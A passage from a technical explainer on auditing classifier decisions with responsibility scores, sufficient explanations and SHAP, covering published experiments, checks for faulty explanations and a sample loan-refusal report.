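The figures make responsibility look better than it is, because it produces many ties. Under responsibility, each decoy also ranked first for about 60% of the records in both experiments, compared with about 15% under the other two indices. Responsibility depends only on the smallest set containing a feature, so it can't distinguish a feature that appears in one small set from a feature that appears in several. An auditor who wants to find the single most suspicious feature would do better with one of the other indices here.

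### Whether a feature matters at all

An auditor may only need to know whether a feature can matter to a decision. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and *necessary* if it belongs to all of them. A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the label, so a necessary feature has change-based responsibility 1. A feature is relevant exactly when its sufficient responsibility is above 0. A relevant feature also scores above 0 under the 2015 definition, because the minimal flipping sets together contain the same features as the minimal sufficient sets.

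Under the original definition, however, a bank that proves a feature irrelevant has not proved that its score is 0. For the applicant (0, 0, 1, 1), the only minimal flipping set is {x1}, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant, yet it scores 1/3.

Proving that a feature is relevant requires finding one set of features that is sufficient for the decision but stops being sufficient when that feature is removed. For the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0), {x2, x4} guarantees a refusal and {x2} does not, so x4 is relevant. Proving that a feature is irrelevant requires ruling out every such set. Huang and colleagues show that deciding relevance is fast for decision trees but NP-hard for free decision diagrams and for monotone classifiers. The leaf-by-leaf method for trees can be too slow for a diagram, which can have far more paths than nodes. Huang and colleagues also show that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ for random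 forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Deciding necessity is easier, and is always fast for trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotone classifiers.

### Converting a network into a circuit

An auditor can convert the whole network once into a form that makes many questions easy to answer, instead of running a solver for each one. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, did this for SHAP scores, not for responsibility. Their classifier labels areas of California as having high or low house prices. It is a *binary neural network*, whose weights are all 1 or −1, with 13 two-valued inputs and one hidden layer of 13 units.

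Turning the network into a logical formula with 2,391 clauses took 1.3 hours, and turning that formula into a circuit with 18,671 nodes took less than a second. In this circuit, at most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time, and the inputs to an AND gate never share a feature. A computer can therefore count the records that make the circuit true by adding at the OR gates and multiplying at the AND gates, once every input to an OR gate covers the same features.

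Bertossi and León then calculated SHAP scores for all 13 features of 100 records. This took 7.7 hours using only the network's inputs and outputs, and 4.2 minutes using the structure of the circuit. The scores were identical. Even including the 1.3 hours spent converting the network into a circuit, the circuit was more than five times as fast. Querying the circuit as a black box was slower than querying the network, so the saving came from using the circuit's structure.

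The experiment is weaker evidence that access helps with responsibility. Thirteen binary features allow only 8,192 records. At 100 queries a second, an outsider could label all of them in 82 seconds and work out every responsibility score from the resulting table. Bertossi and León also labelled every record before their black-box calculations, so most of the 7.7 hours presumably went on averaging. With 40 features, the table would need about a trillion labels. A circuit would then be much more useful if the classifier could be converted into one, but in the worst case conversion time grows exponentially.

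The method of counting changes in trees also works on a circuit for the other label. Each feature value counts as 1 if it differs from the applicant's and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the smallest count at each OR gate and the sum at each AND gate gives the fewest changes needed to get that label, and so the highest responsibility score. The other scores can still be hard to compute, since deciding relevance is NP-hard even for free decision diagrams, a special case of these circuits.

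The choice of population distribution also remains a problem. The study gave every combination of feature values the same probability, but five of the 13 features together record a single fact, the area's position relative to the ocean. Only 5 of their 32 combinations make sense, so 84% of the probability fell on impossible records. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) notes that Bayesian classifiers and random forests can also be converted into suitable circuits, though again this can take a lot of computation.

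### Switching off parts of an image network

For photographs, access to the model offers a different way to hide pixels. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, leave the image alone and switch off the parts of the network that the hidden pixels feed. This avoids having to choose a masking value. Their implementation, ConvAD, works on convolutional networks, in which each unit processes a small window of the layer below. It needs no retraining and runs as follows:

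1. Start with a map that marks each pixel as visible or hidden.
2. After each convolution, work out what fraction of each unit's window was visible.
3. Mark the unit as hidden if that fraction is no higher than a chosen threshold.
4. Set the outputs of hidden units to 0 before they can affect later layers.

Chanchal and colleagues prove that a network altered by ConvAD gives the same output as the original when nothing is hidden. LayerMask, an earlier tool with the same aim, does not guarantee this. But when some pixels are hidden, the altered network's output need not match the original's output on any masked image. ConvAD therefore gives "hidden" a new meaning, and a responsibility score based on it measures something different from a score based on a black mask. Someone who can only query the original network cannot check the ConvAD score.

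The experiments used three convolutional networks and 150 images from each of three datasets. For each image, ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM produced small sufficient sets, once with ConvAD and once with each of several masking values. The researchers then pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and recorded how often the label stayed the same. They report that ConvAD's sets did 30% to 40% better on average than the alternatives and transferred better to other networks, by up to 22%. No single masking value was best for every network and dataset.

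The plain backgrounds make this a fairly demanding test, since they look like masks and so might favour sets found by masking. On backgrounds taken from other photographs, even the ConvAD sets chosen for high confidence kept their label only about 20% of the time. Those photographs already have strong labels, which the pasted pixels must override.

For photographs of an ibex and a platypus, every masking value led to a set of pixels that EfficientNet-V2 labelled correctly but that contained no part of the animal. Only ConvAD's sets included some of it. This suggests that the masks themselves contributed to the label, although a network can also recognise an animal by its surroundings.

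ConvAD does not hide pixels completely, because a window that covers both visible and hidden pixels can stay switched on and leak information from the hidden ones. Scattered pixels make this worse because they create more of these mixed windows. The experiments set the threshold to 0, which switches off only windows that are entirely hidden. By the paper's own formula, this setting lets the most mixed windows through, although the paper describes it as the strictest. ConvAD also requires modifying the network, and it does not yet work on transformers.

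### What each kind of access can prove

Unless noted otherwise, the features in the table are two-valued and "cause" has its original definition. The query counts are for someone who knows nothing about the classifier except the answers to their queries.

| Claim | Proof by queries | Proof with an open model | Cost with an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature scores at least 1/(1+k) | two altered inputs, or one if k = 0 | the same inputs | negligible |
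| None of 100 features scores 1/3 or more | 166,750 altered inputs | sum of the three largest gains, count of changes for each leaf, or solver proof | fast for linear classifiers and trees; can be exponential for networks |
| One of 100 features scores 0 | at least 2^99 altered inputs | no leaf with the other label requires a change to it, or solver proof | fast for trees; can be exponential for linear classifiers and networks |
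| A set keeps the label for any values of the other features | one input for every combination of the others | every leaf with the other label conflicts with the set, the remaining gains are too small, or solver proof | fast for trees and linear classifiers; co-NP-complete for networks |
| A set of pixels keeps the label under one mask | one altered image | the same image | negligible |
| A set of pixels keeps the label with the hidden parts switched off | not possible | one run of the modified network | negligible once someone has modified it; convolutional networks only |
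| A SHAP score is exact for a given product distribution | a label for every possible record | calculation on a suitable circuit | fast once the circuit exists; conversion can be exponential |

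## Testing an explanation and recognising a bad one

An explanation can be wrong because somebody copied a label incorrectly, or because the altered inputs were so strange that the classifier's outputs for them mean little. A reviewer who can query the classifier can test for these and several other faults without trusting the original search.

### The checks in order

1. Repeat the certifying queries, starting with the original input. Two altered inputs confirm that a feature scores at least 1/(1+k), and one masked image confirms that a set of pixels is sufficient under that mask. A different label means that someone recorded it wrongly, that the model or its threshold has changed, or that the input is so close to the borderline that rounding decides it.
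2. Try to remove features from any set that the report calls minimal. If a smaller set does the same job, the search left superfluous features in.
3. Rerun the search with other random starts. Large differences show that the result depended on how the first cuts happened to fall.
4. Change the masking value or, for a Resp score, the population distribution. An explanation that changes a great deal reflects the analyst's assumptions as well as the classifier.
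5. Look for a second explanation. Finding one doesn't refute the first, but it shows that the first was incomplete.
6. Confirm that the altered inputs could really occur. If they couldn't, the explanation may describe only how the classifier handles nonsense.

This order saves work, because there is no point in looking for a second explanation if the first fails its certifying queries. A reviewer can skip the third check for an exact search over a short record, because that search uses no random starts.

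### Wrong models, padded sets and lucky starts

The certifying queries have to run on the same model as the original search, because an explanation for one network is a poor guide to another, even when both label the image correctly. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to explain 1,000 ImageNet photographs on 15 classifiers from five families of networks. They compared the resulting sets of pixels with the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. When they compared the most accurate classifier from each family on photographs that all five labelled correctly, the average coefficient between any two classifiers was only 0.14 to 0.30.

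For the second check, a reviewer can test every subset if the set has two or three features, but a set of 140 pixels has too many subsets to test. Chanchal and colleagues instead estimate how much of such a set is unnecessary. Their test removes pixels at random, favouring those with low scores, until the classifier changes the image's label or its confidence falls below the required level. It repeats this 100 times and averages the share of pixels removed. A high average shows that the set contains many unnecessary pixels, but a low average doesn't prove that the set is minimal.

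Including unnecessary pixels can make an explanation look better than it is. One variant of LayerMask produced pixel sets more than three times as large as those of the next largest method, and other networks often gave these sets the same label. Chanchal and colleagues call this result a red herring, because most of the image was still visible.

Random starts have received less attention. A *seed* is the number that fixes the sequence of random cuts. Kelly and Chockler used seed 0 in all their experiments, and Kelly and colleagues also used a single seed. This makes classifiers easier to compare, but the published averages don't show how much an explanation changes with the seed. A reviewer can find out by running several seeds. If the runs return different sets and every set keeps the label, none of them is wrong. A smaller sufficient set proves that the original included more of the image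 than necessary only if it lies inside the original, because minimal sets can differ in size.

### How far explanations move with the masking value

Chanchal and colleagues also measured how much sufficient sets for the same image overlap when only the masking value changes. For pairs of constant values (minimum, maximum, mean and zero), the Dice coefficients ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. For two sets of the same size, a coefficient of 0.56 means 44% of the pixels in each are missing from the other.

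Agreement between flat colours is also weak evidence, since they may all skew the network's output in the same way. The overlap with sets found by ConvAD, which switches off parts of the network instead of masking pixels, was never above 0.47. A better fourth check therefore includes a different kind of replacement, such as *noisy linear imputation*, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds noise. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it in place of a constant grey, on the grounds that it avoids unnatural images and stops the mask from revealing the class.

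The choice can also change the size of an explanation. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains networks to choose their own sufficient sets, and compares four ways of replacing the other pixels in small photographs:

| Replacement for the other pixels | Average size of the set | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random values close to the original | 9.4% of the image | 87.9% |
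| The most damaging values close to the original that a search could find | 13.0% | 90.4% |
| Zero | 50.8% | 89.8% |
| Random values from the whole range | 50.8% | 16.0% |

Faithfulness is the share of sets that actually kept the label. Small changes to the background leave much of the picture recognisable, so a small set is enough. However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because each kind of replacement was also used in training and so produced a different network.

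For Resp scores, the reviewer should try every population distribution that seems reasonable and check whether the same feature still ranks first.

### Several explanations for one image

An explanation can pass the first four checks and still fail to reveal a fault in the classifier. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". Each of three separate patches is enough to produce this label. Two contain part of the racket and give a confidence of about 0.23. The third shows part of the player's shorts and gives 0.25. Anyone who saw only one of the first two would conclude that the network had recognised the racket, and would miss that it also gives this label to tennis clothes.

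They found the patches with MultEX, which starts from ReX's map of pixel scores. MultEX reveals a small circle of the image at a random position and enlarges it until the label returns. If that fails, it moves the circle towards pixels with higher scores. It then strips superfluous pixels from each successful circle and keeps as many sets as it can within a chosen limit on overlap. In the main experiment, the limit was no overlap at all. These are the results for ResNet50, calculated from the published counts:

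| Image set | Images | More than one set, any confidence | More than one set, at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,923 | 92% | 48% |
| VOC2012 | 1,449 | 80% | 36% |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 84% | 45% |

ImageNet photographs had an average of 3.4 separate sets at any confidence and 1.7 at the stricter threshold. The real numbers may be higher, because MultEX doesn't search every possible set, and no tool could list them all. In an example from the same paper, a classifier checks whether at least half the pixels are green. An all-green image of only ten pixels has 252 minimal sufficient sets, though most overlap.

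A reviewer can look for a second explanation with one query by masking the first and leaving the rest of the image visible. If the label stays the same, the visible part contains another sufficient set. If the label changes, another may still exist, because image classifiers sometimes lose a label when more pixels become visible. For a record, the reviewer can hold fixed one feature from the first set that flipped the label, then search for another.

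A tool that reports dozens of explanations may have a loose definition of an explanation. SAG, an earlier tool, accepts a set if the classifier's confidence in the original label is above a threshold, even if another label ranks higher. With the threshold close to zero, the original label ranked first for only 2% of SAG's ImageNet explanations. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) also collects several sets per image, but requires each set to keep 90% of the original confidence.

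### What stricter explanations cover

Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels a complete explanation if the classifier gives the original label from those pixels alone and a different label when they are masked. A 1-complete explanation must also match the original confidence. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) has since adopted their definitions of sufficient and complete explanations.

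Kelly and Chockler measured these sets on ResNet50, MobileNet (a small network designed for phones) and Swin_t (a transformer). ReX's sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image, but its 1-complete sets averaged 53%. A small patch can therefore be enough for the label even when accounting for the confidence takes half the image. The 1-complete sets varied widely in size, with a standard deviation of about 28% of the image.

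The choice of tool affected the size of 1-complete sets much less than the size of sufficient sets. Sufficient sets averaged 14% of the image with LIME's ranking, and with Grad-CAM's they averaged 5% on ResNet50 and 61% on Swin_t. 1-complete sets averaged 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM, close to ReX's 53%. All these figures are probably too high, because the procedure never removes superfluous pixels.

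Masking a complete explanation also shows how the classifier labels the rest of the image. When Kelly and Chockler did this to a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 changed its label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. ResNet50 seems to have used the masked pixels, around the muzzle, to distinguish the two species. In another photograph, which MobileNet had wrongly labelled "ox", masking changed the label to "moped". A reviewer who sees such an unrelated label should recheck the original classification.

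### Inputs that could not occur

For a record, the last check is whether any applicant could have the altered values. Masked images nearly always fail the equivalent check. Kelly and colleagues write that virtually every altered image ReX creates lies outside the kind of data the classifier learned from. Pasting the explanation onto ordinary photographs is a useful further test.

The size of an explanation is hard to interpret. Across the 15 classifiers, the average sufficient set covered between 5% and 25% of the image. Inception networks needed the largest sets, perhaps because they rely on more of the object or because they perform badly on masked images.

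Kelly and colleagues also suggest using the size of an explanation to spot misclassified photographs. After allowing for differences between models, explanations of wrong labels were larger on average by 2.6% of the image. This difference is too small to identify individual errors reliably, because explanation sizes vary by more than that among correctly labelled photographs.

### A test with known answers

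Nobody knows the exact responsibility of each pixel in a photograph, so comparisons of tools on photographs rely on indirect measures. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses logical formulas instead, because a computer can calculate each variable's responsibility exactly.

The experiment used ten random formulas for each number of variables from 3 to 10. One group of formulas used only AND and OR. The other could also use NOT and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. For each formula, the researchers trained a small neural network with 12 inputs until it predicted every value correctly. They tested the tools on all 4,096 combinations of the 12 inputs, including inputs that the formula didn't use.

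The exact scores came from a full table of the formula's values or, when each variable appears only once in the formula, from a much faster method. The loan rule, x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)), qualifies for the fast method. For the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0), it works in two passes:

1. Work outwards from the innermost part, counting the fewest changes that flip each part. Flipping (x3 AND x4) takes one change, to x4. Flipping (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)) also takes one. Both sides of the outer AND are 0, so flipping the whole rule takes 1 + 1 = 2 changes.
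2. Work back inwards, counting the changes needed elsewhere before each feature can flip the result. The feature x1 needs one change on the other side of the AND, so it scores 1/2. Both x2 and x4 need x1 to change first, so they also score 1/2. The feature x3 can't contribute, so it scores 0.

B-ReX, the version of ReX in this test, divides the variables into blocks and sets some of them to "unassigned". It scores a block by the fewest other blocks that must be unassigned before unassigning this one loses the output, then divides the blocks with positive scores again. It chooses the new blocks so that each has about the same total score, which splits up the important variables and groups the unimportant ones. (The printed formula also counts the block itself, which would give a counterfactual cause 1/2 instead of 1.)

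B-ReX uses change-based responsibility, while ReX aims for sufficient responsibility on images. Good results for B-ReX are therefore only indirect evidence for ReX's pixel scores.

The distance measure was the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. The exact scores and the tool's scores must each be rescaled to add up to 1, giving lists p and q. If m is their average, the divergence is

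½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m).

It is 0 when the lists are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no positive entries in common. For the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0), a tool that gave all four features equal scores would have a divergence of about 0.14, or 0.10 with natural logarithms. The paper doesn't state which it uses. The table gives the average divergences, where lower is better:

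| Tool | AND/OR, 3 variables | AND/OR, 10 variables | With NOT and XOR, 3 variables | With NOT and XOR, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
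| Input × gradient | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.342 |

B-ReX came first for every size and both kinds of formula. Like B-ReX, Shapley values and KernelSHAP need only queries, while the other four tools use the network's internals. The comparison favours B-ReX because it is the only tool designed to estimate responsibility. SHAP scores can be negative, and the paper doesn't explain how negative scores were converted into probabilities.

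Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also repeated a test by other researchers that measures how often a tool's top features are exactly the relevant ones. B-ReX scored at least 98% on simple AND, OR and XOR formulas. On (x1 XOR x2) AND (x3 XOR x4), it scored 64%, behind saliency at 77% and DeepLift at 73%.

The results are weak evidence about large classifiers. B-ReX's lead shrinks as formulas grow. The best rival's divergence was more than three times as high with three variables but only about one and a half times as high with ten. With 12 inputs, an analyst could query every case and wouldn't need an approximation. Variables in a formula can also be left unassigned, whereas parts of a photograph can only be masked, and the network may misinterpret the masks. Because the measure rescales the scores, a tool that halved every responsibility would still get a perfect result. The benchmark is more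 useful for rejecting tools, since one that can't find the relevant variables in a small formula is unlikely to find the relevant pixels in a photograph.

### When a model treats test queries differently

All these checks assume that the provider's model treats a reviewer's queries like real inputs. In 2020, researchers exploited this assumption to fool LIME and SHAP. Their classifiers, like those in the earlier test by Biradar and colleagues, used a detector to avoid applying the biased rule to artificial records.

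The same trick can work against responsibility scores. Imagine a bank whose program checks whether a record matches an application in its files. If it does, the program refuses applicants from Harlem and lends to everyone else. If it doesn't, the program decides by income. The bank refuses an applicant from Harlem who has a low income. An analyst changes her address to Brooklyn, but the new record matches no application, so the program uses her income and refuses again. The analyst then restores the address and raises her income. This record matches no application either, so the program grants the loan. If these are the only two features, income scores 1 and address scores 0, even though the bank refused her because of her address.

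Every certifying query gives the same label when repeated, and the scores are correct for the program as a whole, since the detector is part of it. But the scores describe how the program labels test queries. A real applicant from Brooklyn with the same low income would get the loan.

A cruder detector that caught only implausible records would fail here, because a record with a Brooklyn address looks ordinary. The record would go to the biased rule, and the resulting grant would expose the role of the address. Certificates that change one or two values are therefore harder to evade than methods that need many implausible inputs. ReX is more vulnerable because nearly all its queries are masked images, which a detector could easily recognise. A provider could label ordinary photographs with one network and masked ones with another, and ReX would explain the second network.

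In Biradar and colleagues' test, responsibility scores usually exposed the hidden bias, though with many ties. The published tests of ReX, B-ReX and MultEX use ordinary classifiers, so they don't show how these tools would perform against a dishonest provider.

A reviewer can make evasion harder by mixing altered records with real applications and sending them through the same channel. Past decisions are better evidence. If the bank's files contain two applicants who differed only in their address and received different decisions, the address mattered to at least one real decision, even if the test queries showed no effect. Finding no such pair doesn't show that the address was irrelevant, because near-identical applicants are rare.

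### A specimen report

The sample report below explains the refusal of the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0). The analyst was limited to 11 queries, enough to test the original record and every change to one or two features. A report on an image should also give the masking value, the seed, the number of starts and any confidence threshold. Kelly and Chockler's experiments used a masking value of 0, a seed of 0 and 20 starts.

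| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Loan refused. The applicant has a steady job (x3 = 1), but no account (x1 = 0), no guarantor (x2 = 0) and too much debt (x4 = 0). |
| Model | The version that made the decision, with the same threshold. The bank ran the queries on a test copy. |
| Score used | Change-based responsibility, original definition of cause. |
| Results | Account 1/2, guarantor 1/2, debt 1/2, job at most 1/3. |
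| Certifying inputs for the account | (0, 1, 1, 0) refused, then (1, 1, 1, 0) granted. |
| Certifying inputs for the guarantor | (1, 0, 1, 0) refused, then (1, 1, 1, 0) granted. |
| Certifying inputs for the debt | (1, 0, 1, 0) refused, then (1, 0, 1, 1) granted. |
| Why no score is higher | The classifier refused all four records with a single change. No change to the job altered the label, alone or after one other change. |
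| Choices made | All four features could change, in any combination. No masking value or population distribution was needed. |
| Smallest sets of changes that lead to a grant | Account and guarantor, or account and debt. Neither change in a pair is enough alone. |
| Queries spent | 11 for the search and 11 to repeat it. All the labels matched. |
| Not ruled out | The job could score 1/3 or 1/4. An applicant without an account might still get a loan, because the analyst tested seven of the eight such records and not (0, 1, 0, 1). The live system might treat applications differently from the test copy. |
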